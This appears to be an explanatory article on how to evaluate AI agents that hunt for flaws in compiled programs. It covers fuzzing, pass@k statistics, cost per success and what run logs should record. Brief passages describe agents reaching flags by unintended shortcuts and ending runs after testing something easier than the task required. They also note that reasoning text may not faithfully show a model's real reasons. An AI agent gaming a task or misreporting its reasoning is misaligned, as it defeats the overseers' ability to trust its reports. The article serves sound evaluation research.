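# Judging how AI agents search programs for security flaws, beyond the final success rate

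## How an agent searches a binary, and what a success rate leaves out

Vulnerability discovery is the search for mistakes in software that an attacker could exploit, for instance to read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. Some of this work starts from source code, the text that programmers write, but much of it has to start from a binary, the compiled machine code, because makers of commercial software and devices seldom publish their source. Researchers now use agents for this work. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reasons about the information it has, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step.

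Such agents are already capable. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes one that found 39 previously unknown flaws in Windows components without source code. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in all 12 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. However, a set-up error gave the model more access at the start than AISI intended.

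Most tests of these agents end in a single success rate, which is the share of tasks or runs that reach the final goal. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The success rate doesn't show whether the agent worked out where the flaw was or found it by trying many things, and that distinction makes little sense without some idea of what the search involves.

### What compilation removes and what the tools give back

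A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, which doesn't need most of what makes source code readable. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what is lost. Comments, the names of variables and functions, and much of the information about data types vanish or survive only in part. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses. The fields of a structured record become reads and writes at fixed distances from some starting point. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one field of a Windows printing object appears in the recovered code as whatever lies 80 bytes past the object's beginning. When optimising, the compiler may also copy a small function into every function that calls it, which removes a boundary the programmer drew.

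Vendors then commonly strip the binary, deleting the table of function names and addresses and the debugging information that links machine code to lines of source. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows a program in which a function originally named deadlock_search ends up with a label made from its memory address.

No tool can undo all this exactly, because many different source programs compile to the same machine code, as *SoK* (2026) points out in a review of source-code recovery. The practical aim is readable code that behaves the same way. A disassembler turns raw bytes into a list of processor instructions. A decompiler goes further and produces approximate C-like code, filling in missing types and names with substitutes. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) gives the placeholder type undefined4 and the invented name uVar1 as typical. Analysis software can also draw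 a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and list every place in the program that refers to a given address. These are all static analysis, which means reading the program without running it. A debugger works on the running program. It can pause execution at a chosen instruction, move forward one instruction at a time and display the values the processor is holding, as Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) explain in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*.

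Human analysts use the same tools, but an agent relies on a language model, which can take in only so much text at once. Lee and colleagues note that decompiling a single function can yield thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The agent therefore sees the program in pieces, and its progress depends heavily on which piece it asks for next.

### A short search

For *Implicit Patterns in LLM-Based Binary Analysis*, Li, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected logs of agents examining 521 binaries from device firmware. Each log records a run's reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs in order. In one example, the agent first asks for basic facts and learns that the program is built for a 32-bit ARM processor and has 26 functions. It reads the function where execution begins and a couple of its neighbours. Then it lists the text stored in the program and finds "cmd" and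 "system", a hint that the program issues commands to the operating system. It asks for every use of a function named doSystemCmd and gets three places.

That function is dangerous because the operating system will carry out whatever text reaches it. To find out whether an outsider can influence the text, the agent reads twenty instructions at one of the calls, then the thirty before it, and looks for where the text comes from. In a program named 3322ip, Li and colleagues record commands built from templates such as "ip rule del to %s", where the program replaces %s as it runs. If the replacement comes from the network unchecked, an attacker may be able to add a second command. If it is a constant inside the program, the call is harmless and the agent can stop investigating it.

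At this point the agent has a hypothesis. An agent with a debugger could test it by supplying a recognisable marker as input and checking whether the marker reaches the call intact. Li and colleagues gave their agents only tools for reading, but Lee and colleagues built a system, SLYP, that includes this testing stage. Its agent writes a small program that exercises the suspect code on a live Windows machine, runs it under a debugger, reads the result and revises, until the debugger records a crash or the budget runs out. The finished product is a proof of concept, an input that demonstrates the flaw, usually by crashing the program. An agent's harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and budget, determines which of these steps the agent can take.

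### Fuzzing, or search by volume

Long before language models, researchers used fuzzing to find flaws with hardly any understanding of the program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines fuzzing as repeatedly running a program with generated inputs, which may be malformed. The fuzzer checks for crashes and keeps going. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has helped to find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 other bugs in open-source projects, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025).

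With more machines, fuzzing finds the same flaws sooner but few additional ones. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used data from more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 programs. They modelled extra machines by compressing the recorded timings, as if each campaign had generated its inputs faster, and assumed that the machines would lose no time coordinating. In this model, doubling the machines halved the time needed to find the same flaws. But finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines again, because very few inputs trigger the flaws that remain after the easy ones are found.

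Even fuzzers don't search entirely blindly. Shirai and colleagues note that most modern ones track which parts of the code each input reaches and try to reach more. Such a fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new code and varies them further, so earlier inputs guide later ones a little.

### Three gaps in the score

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators miss when they judge agents on binaries by success rate alone. On very hard tasks every run fails, so every agent scores zero and the scores don't show how the agents differ. The security company Irregular had this problem with a test set of real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, says that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 17%, but neither solved any of the "elite" ones. One model probably did better than the other on the elite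 challenges, but the success rate doesn't show which.

A score of zero also doesn't show where the agent failed. An agent that understood the program's central algorithm and got stuck one step from the end scores the same as one that never opened the file. Lee and colleagues gave two general-purpose coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, a set of Windows components with 64 vulnerable functions. Codex found 61 of them and Claude Code found 49, but in their standard form neither produced a valid proof of concept. A test that counted only confirmed crashes would have given both the same zero as an agent that had found nothing.

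Successes are ambiguous too. Many tests use capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that an agent solves by recovering a hidden string, the flag. These puzzles and their solutions are often published online and can end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. An agent that submits the right flag may have analysed the binary, remembered the answer or guessed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI as writing that the models in its own network test "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them". That may well be right, but the evidence has to come from what the agents did during the runs, because a count of 12 successes in 12 runs could not establish it.

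### Skilled analysis and brute force

As a working definition, skilled analysis is search in which the agent uses evidence from the program to narrow what it examines next. Brute-force search relies on trying many things and makes little use of what earlier steps revealed. These are two ends of a scale, with a fuzzer that sends random inputs at the brute-force end and one that tracks which code its inputs reach slightly closer to skilled analysis. The search for doSystemCmd is much closer to the skilled end, because the agent used each result to choose its next request.

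Neither term has much to do with whether an agent resembles a person. An agent can read 200 functions in an order no human analyst would choose and still be doing skilled analysis, if what it learns from one function affects what it does with the others. Using a fuzzer doesn't determine which term applies either. An agent that reads the code, picks out the one routine that handles untrusted files and fuzzes only that routine has used analysis to decide where to apply volume.

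It also helps to distinguish the effort within a run from the number of runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two ways to spend a fixed budget. An evaluator can give the agent one long attempt, in which it can explore and correct its mistakes, or several shorter independent attempts, in the hope that at least one succeeds. Both options allow either kind of search, since an agent can try a million inputs in a single run or read the program carefully in each of fifty runs. Someone who hears that a flaw "took fifty attempts" therefore needs to know whether each attempt was a separate run or one try within a run.

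### What each kind of search predicts

Suppose that every try has the same small chance p of success and that no try learns from another. The chance of at least one success in n tries is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. Only the total number of tries matters, so one run of 1,000 tries is worth exactly as much as ten runs of 100, and a thousand failures bring the searcher no closer to the goal. With skilled analysis the division of the budget should matter a good deal. Ten short runs each begin from nothing and repeat the same opening steps, while one long run can build on its own findings. (An agent that commits early to a wrong lead may still do better with a fresh start.)

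On its own, a curve of success against budget gives limited information about how an agent searches. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount. Similarly, Böhme and Falk's fuzzers found about the same number of extra flaws with each doubling of machines. But any search method can produce such a curve if the tasks vary widely enough in difficulty, because each doubling brings another group of tasks within reach.

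Giving an agent clues reveals more about how it searches, if the evaluator picks the right ones. Naming the function that contains the flaw helps both a fuzzer and an agent that reads code for its meaning, because it leaves less code to search. Restoring the original names of functions and variables should help only the agent, because those names don't affect how a fuzzer runs.

In theory, program size most sharply separates brute force from search guided by evidence. An agent that inspects functions in random order will check about 500 on average to find the flawed one in a program of 1,000, and about 4,000 in a program of 8,000. If each piece of evidence instead rules out half of the remaining functions, the search takes about 10 steps in the smaller program and 13 in the larger. In practice, the difference is less clear. *Feedback-Driven Execution for LLM-Based Binary Analysis* (Zhang,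 Li and Wang, 2026) describes how agents lose earlier information and accumulate errors as their chains of reasoning grow, and how large binaries contain too many paths for them to follow at once. A drop in success on bigger programs is therefore weak evidence of brute force. A better comparison adds code unrelated to the flaw without changing the length of the path to the flaw.

When an agent repeats a task, brute force should succeed on some runs and fail on others, at unpredictable moments and by different routes. Skilled analysis should be more consistent, with runs that rely on the same evidence and tend to fail at the same step when they fail. But consistency alone is weak evidence of skill, because an agent that remembers the answer will also be consistent, as will a brute-force search with a budget large enough that it almost always succeeds.

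### What depends on the answer

In May 2026 AISI reported that its strongest models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber test suite, which stopped at 12 hours of human work, and that the suite could not show how sharply reliability would fall on longer ones. Forecasting performance on longer tasks therefore requires an assumption about how the agent searches, which is one reason to study the search itself. If the agent relies on volume, a program ten times the size might take ten times as much work, but if it relies on analysis, the length of the path to the flaw matters more than the size of the program.

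Cost estimates have the same problem. Irregular has proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network cost $168, and every run succeeded, so its cost per success was also roughly $168. An agent that costs $10 a run and succeeds once in fifty runs costs $500 per success, and a buyer who sees only the successful run will underestimate that cost by a factor of fifty. AISI expects cost per success to fall at first as the limit on each run increases, then to rise, because a higher limit also prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

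How an agent searches also affects what needs repair. More runs will help an agent that succeeds by making many attempts, but may do nothing for one that misreads the same function every time. The coding agents that found most of the Windows flaws but could not confirm any of them had a narrower problem. They became competitive at producing proofs of concept when Lee and colleagues gave them specialised tools for exploring and debugging Windows programs.

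## Repeated runs: how far counting successes can separate skill from luck

Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions can take different paths and end differently. An evaluator who repeats a task enough times can estimate how often an agent succeeds and whether one model does better than another. It is much harder to work out from the same counts how the agent searches.

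### One flaw, a hundred runs

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, from May 2025, describes an early experiment with published counts, which used source code rather than a binary. Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on ksmbd, a component of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had already found one flaw there by hand, a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it, although an attacker may since have put something else there. To recognise this one, a reader has to work out what makes the program release the memory, which paths through the code fail to replace it afterwards, and what other code might still use it.

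o3 had no tools and could not ask for more code, so it wasn't working as an agent. Each run consisted of one prompt, containing about 3,300 lines of code, and one answer. This makes the results easier to interpret, because nothing carried over from one run to the next. Heelan also gave the model a good deal of help. The prompt contained all the code needed to understand the flaw, named the type of flaw to look for and urged the model to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm.

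o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in all 100. Heelan then gave o3 a much larger piece of the program, about 12,000 lines, and it found the same flaw only once in 100 runs. While reading the other outputs, though, Heelan came across a report of a flaw that he had not known about, a similar use-after-free in the code that logs a user off. Willison (2025), in a short post under the same title, puts its frequency at 1 run in 100. Heelan gives no count for it.

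The number of false alarms is less certain. Heelan reports that in the first test of 100 runs, o3 succeeded in 8 and concluded that there was no flaw in 66, and that "the remaining 28 reports" were false positives. These add up to 102. Heelan switches from counting runs to counting reports, so a run or two may have produced more than one report, or the total may be a mistake. Either way, o3 raised about 3.5 false alarms for every correct report. With the larger piece of code, Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

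Models have improved so much since then that the 8% is only of historical interest as a measure of ability, but it is still a convenient number for working out how much we can learn from repeated runs.

### How many runs it takes

The formula for independent tries also applies to runs. The probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, which evaluators call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At o3's rate of 8%, ten runs give a 57% chance of at least one success, and 28 runs give 90%. At the 1% rate with more code, reaching 90% takes 230 runs. Each of those prompts was also nearly four times as long, so the model would have to process roughly thirty times as much text for the same chance of finding the flaw.

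The formula works for any source of p. A model that has to make three inferences to find a flaw, and gets each one right 43% of the time, independently, will succeed in about 8% of runs. So will a model that picks one of twelve suspicious-looking places at random. Heelan found a hint about which was closer to the truth by rereading o3's reports. He had proposed repairing the known flaw by clearing the reference to the released memory. This was insufficient because two connections can share one session, and the second may use the memory just before the reference is cleared. Some of o3's correct reports made the same mistake and others recognised the problem, but all of them count equally toward the 8 successes.

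Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which run succeeded. At o3's rates, 28 runs would produce about two correct reports and eight false ones, with no obvious way to tell them apart. Heelan argued in a reply to a reader that a tool could produce 99% nonsense and still be useful if there was a way to filter the nonsense out. Filtering is easy when success produces a crash or a captured flag, but a person has to check written reports, and that work grows with every additional run.

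### Is 8 more than 3?

Heelan describes o3 as a two- to threefold improvement over Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the comparison rests on only eleven successes, eight in 100 runs for o3 and three in 100 for Sonnet. A 95% confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in each rate as a range, calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. The interval is roughly 4% to 15% for o3 and 1% to 8.5% for Sonnet.

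The two intervals overlap, which can happen even when the difference is real. Fisher's exact test is more informative because it compares the success counts directly. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five. The data are therefore compatible with both a large improvement and none. An evaluator would need about 325 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 8% and 3%.

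Other comparisons in the same experiment are firmer. If o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were equally good, a gap as wide as 8 to 0 would appear less than 1% of the time. Successes also fell from 8 to 1 when Heelan added more code. A fall that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so the extra code probably made the task harder. A count of zero doesn't prove that a model is incapable, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 runs about one time in twenty.

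The same uncertainty affects any plan based on the 8% rate. At that rate, a 90% chance of at least one success requires 28 runs, but it would require 15 if the true rate is 15% and 57 if it is 4%.

Some differences are so large that luck is not a plausible explanation. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, although the counts don't show how it did so.

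### The same average from two different agents

An average over many tasks can hide how much luck affects the results. With one run per task, an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on average, and so does an agent that solves every task half the time. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to run each task repeatedly and measure both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and the stricter pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed.

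| Agent | One run | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Additional runs help the second agent a lot but don't help the first. An attacker who needs only one success would choose the second, while a company that wants the same check to work every night would probably prefer the first, at least for the tasks it can solve. We can't conclude from this that the first agent is skilled and the second lucky, because the first may have memorised half the answers, and the second may analyse every program competently but go wrong at a point where two leads look equally good.

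Real agents fall in between, as a small experiment with binaries shows. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CYBERBINGYM*, ran OpenAI's Codex three times on each of 20 tasks from their benchmark, which is built from known flaws in real software. They estimated the result for two runs by averaging over every pair of the three. The share of tasks on which Codex produced an input that triggered the flaw rose from 68.3% with one run to 83.3% with two and 90.0% with three. The share on which it used a flaw to capture a flag from a running service was much lower, at 11.7%, 20.0% and 25.0%.

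These averages are enough to reconstruct how the successes were distributed. Codex triggered the flaw in all three runs on nine tasks, in two runs on five, in one run on four, and never on the remaining two. Pass^3 was therefore 45%, half of pass@3. Codex captured the flag twice on two tasks, once on three and never on fifteen. It did not capture the flag in all three runs on any task, so pass^3 was zero, and one successful attack was not a good reason to expect the next run to succeed.

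The fifteen tasks without a captured flag are harder to interpret. If Codex had a 12% chance of success in each run, it would still fail all three runs on about 68% of these tasks. Three runs are too few to distinguish a task the agent cannot solve from one it would solve occasionally.

Wijayadi and colleagues give an average cost of $35.53 for one run and $106.59 for three. All 60 runs therefore cost about $2,130 in total, or roughly $305 for each of the seven flags captured. Codex succeeded on five different tasks, so the cost per solved task was about $426.

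### Why discoveries become rarer

In a long search, successes often come quickly at first and then become rare. This pattern may not be evidence of skill. The agent could have recognised the most promising leads, followed them first and then run out, but treating the slowdown as a sign of this assumes that a random searcher would find flaws at a steady rate.

But a random searcher doesn't find new flaws at a steady rate if some are easier to find than others. Böhme and Falk compare fuzzing to drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. Common colours appear almost at once, and after that most draws repeat colours already seen. If each try finds flaw i with probability p_i, the expected number of different flaws found after n tries is the sum of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all flaws.

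A program might have ten flaws that each turn up once in 10 tries on average, ten that turn up once in 100 and ten that turn up once in 1,000. A searcher that learns nothing from earlier tries will find about 8 of the 30 flaws in its first 10 tries, about 17 within 100 and about 26 within 1,000. Its rate of discovery falls from nearly one new flaw per try to about one per hundred tries, even though its method never changes.

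Böhme and Falk plotted the chance of finding a given flaw against the number of machines, on a scale where each step doubles the number. The chance typically stayed near zero, climbed steeply and then levelled off near certainty. The climb comes at different points for flaws of different difficulty, so adding up many of these curves gives a nearly straight line for the total number of flaws found.

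Language models show the same effect on tasks unrelated to binaries. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines repeated attempts at mathematical problems and at tricking models into breaking their rules. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as attempts were added, as the formula for independent attempts predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell much more slowly, because a few problems with extremely low success rates came to dominate the average. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not show this slower decline in its average, although its individual problems followed the formula.

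Keeping the task fixed is more informative. An evaluator can then calculate, for each hour, what share of the runs that have not yet succeeded do so in that hour. This share stays constant if each try is independent and equally likely to succeed, but it should rise over time if the agent is building on its findings. It can also fall if the agent has committed to a hopeless lead in some of the runs. Measuring this takes dozens of runs on a single task, and few evaluators of agents pay for that many.

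### What fuzzing researchers learned about chance

Fuzzing researchers met these problems earlier, because fuzzers are random by design. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers and found flaws in every evaluation. Seventeen papers did not mention how many times the researchers had run each experiment, which probably meant once. Of the fifteen that repeated their experiments, twelve gave no indication of how much the results varied.

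Klees and colleagues then showed that this mattered, using more than 50,000 hours of processor time. They compared a popular fuzzer, AFL, with a variant called AFLFast. In one pair of runs on a program named nm, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800, so AFL looked better. But over 30 runs, the median was about 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast.

Averages could mislead as well. On an image program, AFLFast had a median of 51 crashes against 39 for AFL, but even with thirty 24-hour runs, a Mann-Whitney test could not rule out chance. This test checks whether results from one fuzzer tend to be higher than results from the other. It doesn't require the results to follow a bell curve, which is useful when a few runs find hundreds of crashes and others find none.

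The winner could also depend on when the experiment stopped. In another comparison on nm, with different starting files, AFLFast led after six hours, with a median of 4 crashes to AFL's 0. After 24 hours, AFL led 14 to 8. Both differences were statistically significant. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend plotting discoveries over time, in runs of at least 24 hours.

Many papers counted crashing inputs after using an automatic rule to remove duplicates. For one program, AFL's rule left 57,142 supposedly unique crashes. Klees and colleagues applied the developers' later repairs one at a time and found that nine of them accounted for every crash. A fuzzer with thousands more crashes than its rival might therefore have found hardly any more flaws. Counting an agent's reports could mislead in the same way if the agent describes one flaw in forty reports.

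A different approach estimates what a search is still likely to find. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats the parts of a program's behaviour as species and the fuzzer's inputs as samples from the wild, and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. After 100 hours of one campaign, that chance was about 2 in 100 million, so reaching the next new path through the program would take about 50 million more inputs on average. A new path need not contain a flaw, so the chance of finding a new flaw was at most this high.

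Ecologists often estimate the chance that the next sample will contain a new species by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. The same calculation works for flaws found by agents. If Willison's count is right, Heelan's larger test found two real flaws, each once in 100 runs. That suggests roughly a 2% chance that the next run would find a new real flaw, although an estimate based on two observations is very rough.

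### Several runs as one campaign

Thirty repetitions are affordable for a fuzzer but often not for an agent. Running Codex thirty times on each of the 20 CyberBinGym tasks would have cost more than $21,000. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn as much as possible from fewer runs when evaluating agents for penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

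Conde and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and spread of repeated runs. For comparing agents, they also recommend reporting a significance test (Welch's t-test), which shows whether chance could easily explain the difference, and an effect size (Cohen's d), which expresses the difference relative to the normal variation between runs. With only a few runs, the test will miss many real differences, and they warn against reading an insignificant result as proof that two agents are equal.

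They also merge the findings from all runs on a target, remove duplicates and score the result as a single campaign, because a client who commissions several tests cares about the combined list of flaws. A language model used as a judge compares each report with a list of known flaws, and a matching step then ensures that each flaw earns credit only once. On average, the chosen judge misclassified about one of 50 reports that security researchers had already sorted by hand.

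Conde and colleagues tried this with three agent systems on three deliberately vulnerable applications that contained 108 known flaws. They ran each configuration three times, and no single run found every flaw. The effect of pooling the runs varied widely. Strix, using Claude Sonnet, nearly doubled the share of known flaws it found and remained fairly precise. PentAGI, using the same model, accumulated so many false alarms that, on a measure that gives extra weight to precision, its pooled score was lower than its average for one run.

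Variation between Strix's runs was useful because different runs found different flaws. Pass^k would penalise an agent for this variation. However, the increase in flaws found over repeated runs doesn't explain why the runs differed. An agent would cover more of the program with each run whether it chose pages at random or followed a different sensible line of reasoning each time.

### The price of a real discovery

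Laboratories that announce a model has found an important flaw often don't say how many runs found nothing. Carlini and colleagues did report the total number of runs in their search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

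Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full $20,000 overstates the cost of this flaw, since it also paid for the other findings. If there were forty others, the average would be about $500 per finding, though many may have been much less serious. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost about $10,000 over several hundred runs and found several important flaws.

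The thousand runs that produced one flaw were not repetitions of one task, so they don't imply a success rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues told each agent to concentrate on a different file, to avoid finding the same flaws again and again. They had first asked the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and they started with the highest ratings. To judge the model's skill, we need to know how often an agent succeeds when it looks at the right file. That rate could be high if only one agent looked there and it found the flaw, but if fifty looked and only one found it, the discovery owed much more to luck.

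The search also combined analysis with brute force. Rating the files narrowed the search by analysis, and in a typical run the agent read code, formed a suspicion and ran the program to test it. The researchers then repeated this on file after file, as a fuzzing campaign might. A buyer can learn a lot about the search's price from the fact that it took a thousand runs, but not how far the agent relied on skilled analysis rather than brute force.

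### When success is steady

Brute force can produce a high pass^k if each run includes enough guesses, even though a high pass^k may look like the best evidence of skill that counting can offer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 independent guesses per run, each with a 0.5% chance of being right. It will succeed in more than 99% of runs, and ten runs in a row will all succeed about 94% of the time. By success counts alone, this agent is more reliable than any of the real ones above.

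Contamination can also make success steady, and more runs will then only make the evaluator more confident in a number that measures memorisation. Confidence intervals don't help, because they describe uncertainty about the success rate, not its cause. Carlini and colleagues give contamination as a major reason for moving from known flaws to previously unreported ones, which a model cannot have memorised from earlier reports.

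This rules out recall of the specific answer, but a model may still recognise a familiar type of mistake. A reader of Heelan's post objected that the new ksmbd flaw closely resembled the one Heelan had been testing for, and the prompt had told o3 which type to look for. But human experts do much of their work by recognising known patterns in unfamiliar code, so doing the same is hardly a reason to deny the model credit.

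A more practical difficulty is that new flaws eventually become public. Until then, an evaluator can repeat a test on one as often as the budget allows and be sure that the model is not remembering the answer. Once the developers publish a repair, later models may train on it, and the same test may then measure their memory.

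## What to log, and how far a log can be trusted

An evaluator can learn how an agent searched only from what the harness saved. Most of a log records events, such as which function the agent opened and when. The agent's reasoning text is weaker evidence, because the reason the agent gives for a step may have had little to do with its choice.

### What a log should contain

Li and colleagues write each step of a run as s_i = (a_i, o_i, r_i), where a_i is the action (the command the agent issued), o_i is the observation (the tool's output), and r_i is the agent's reasoning state up to that point. Nobody can observe a reasoning state directly, so they log the text the agent wrote alongside each command.

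The following log is invented. It describes a short run on a program with 40 functions.

| Step | Time | Reasoning text | Tool call | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:04 | "See what the program can do." | list imported functions | 31 names, including system |
| 2 | 0:09 | "system runs commands. Who uses it?" | find uses of system | set_host, reboot |
| 3 | 0:15 | "set_host probably handles user input." | decompile set_host | 61 lines; called by parse_form |
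| 4 | 0:31 | "The command in reboot is constant, so skip it." | decompile parse_form | 140 lines |
| Reset | 0:52 | Summary: "set_host passes a host name to system. reboot is safe." | | |
| 5 | 0:58 | "I need the exact code." | decompile set_host | 61 lines |
| 6 | 1:20 | "Test the host field." | run test.py | 5,000 inputs, no crashes |
| End | 3:02 | | | Token limit reached; $0.31 spent |

An evaluator can compute several measures without the reasoning text. The agent made six calls and opened functions three times, but saw only two different functions, so it covered 5% of the program and one of its three views was a repeat. Both of its moves between functions followed a link in the call graph, since parse_form calls set_host. Each call in steps 2 to 5 concerns something an earlier output had named, which suggests the agent was using what it found.

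Between steps 4 and 5, the harness replaced the agent's context (the text the model can see) with a short summary. If the log leaves out this reset, the second reading of set_host looks like a sign of doubt, but the agent reread the code because it was no longer in its context. Long runs often need such resets. Half of the runs that Li and colleagues analysed had 160 steps or more, too many for their models to hold in full. The researchers recorded the resets but ignored them when analysing the agents' behaviour.

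The log should also contain the summary, because a mistake in it can affect everything that follows. In the invented run, the agent never looked at the command in reboot. After the reset, it has only a note that reboot is safe, with nothing to show that this was a guess.

Evaluators also need the files the agent produced. Without test.py, they can't tell whether the 5,000 inputs were random or aimed at a particular weakness.

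Finally, the log should record why the run ended. An agent that hits a limit might have succeeded with a larger budget, but one that stops early has treated the task as finished. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on installing and running software from 51 research papers. Of the 255 runs, 181 failed, and in 102 of these failures the agent ended the run itself. Often it had tested something different from what the task required, or something easier. A larger budget would probably not have helped those agents, because they hadn't used up the one they had.

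### Existing set-ups

The simplest approach is to record every use of one tool. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same 61 operations in IDA Pro, a widely used disassembler and decompiler, and logged each call with its arguments, output and time. An earlier study had recorded people using IDA Pro on the same two programs, so Doria and colleagues could compute measures such as coverage and repeat views for both groups. They first had to sort people's clicks and agents' tool calls into shared categories, such as reading code or following references, because the two aren't directly equivalent.

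AISI's Inspect toolkit runs many kinds of evaluation and saves the conversation with the model, including tool calls and outputs for whichever tools the evaluator supplies. An auditor can therefore return to old runs with a new question, such as whether an agent reached the flag by an unintended shortcut.

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026; also named CyberExplorer) requires the agent to do some of the recording. It places 40 vulnerable web services, not binaries, in one environment and lets agents decide which to attack. Agents submit findings through a standard tool interface and must label each one with a stage of the attack and a type of evidence, from a raw observation to a demonstrated impact. The software adds every finding to a live knowledge graph, and in one mode it also prompts the agent to identify the earlier finding that led to the new one.

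These links would be hard to reconstruct from tool calls, but they depend on the agent's own account. Recording them may also change the search, since the agent can use the graph as a memory during the run. The size of the graph partly reflects how readily an agent reports findings. GPT 5.2 recorded 1,569 findings and captured seven correct flags, while DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded 120 and captured eight.

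### Why steps are a poor unit of effort

The number of steps is an unreliable measure of how hard an agent worked, because one command can do far more than another. In an example from Li and colleagues, a command that lists every function in the program and a command that displays five instructions each count as one step.

Scripts make the problem worse. In the invented log, running a script that tested 5,000 inputs took one step, the same as reading one function. An agent that relies on brute force could therefore have a much shorter log than one that reads the program carefully.

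More tool calls don't reliably mean better analysis. Among the open-weight models that Doria and colleagues tested, runs with more calls tended to score higher, with rank correlations of 0.8 on one program and 0.6 on the other, probably because some of these agents gave up almost immediately. Among the three leading proprietary models, there was no significant relationship between number of calls and score.

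Other units have their own problems, and they can rank the same models differently. Rani and colleagues report these averages for three of their six models:

| Model | Rounds of interaction | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40 | $5.16 | 13 minutes |
| Qwen 3.5 | 346 | $2.05 | 19 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 116 | $2.01 | 44 minutes |

Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.5 cost the most, Qwen 3.5 used the most rounds and DeepSeek V4 Pro took the longest, so any of these three could be said to have made the most effort, depending on the measure.

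Token counts are better for comparing runs of one model than for comparing different models. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), models differ much more in how much of their reasoning they write out than in the kinds of reasoning they do, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens may have done no more work than one that writes 2,000. Even for a single model, more tokens don't mean more progress. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested used more tokens on failed runs than on successful ones. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 2.69 million tokens on failures and 1.63 million on successes.

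It can also be unclear whose effort to count. In one case from Rani and colleagues, six agents worked on the same web service in turn, each starting with notes from those before it. The sixth captured the flag in four rounds, for $0.30. The first five had already found the weakness, worked out how the service filtered commands and ruled out the common ways around the filter. A separate model that reviewed the fifth agent's work had then suggested the technique that succeeded. Someone who read only the sixth agent's log could mistake its success for quick insight or a lucky guess. Together the six agents used 36 rounds and cost $4.05. When agents share a run, the log has to cover all of them and show what each one received from the others.

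The best unit depends on the question. A buyer needs the total cost, while someone studying the search needs to know how many different functions the agent read and how many inputs it tried.

### Does the reasoning text give the real reason?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that people increasingly use reasoning text as an audit log, and warns that these audits are unsound if the text doesn't reflect the model's computation. Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the model's answer.

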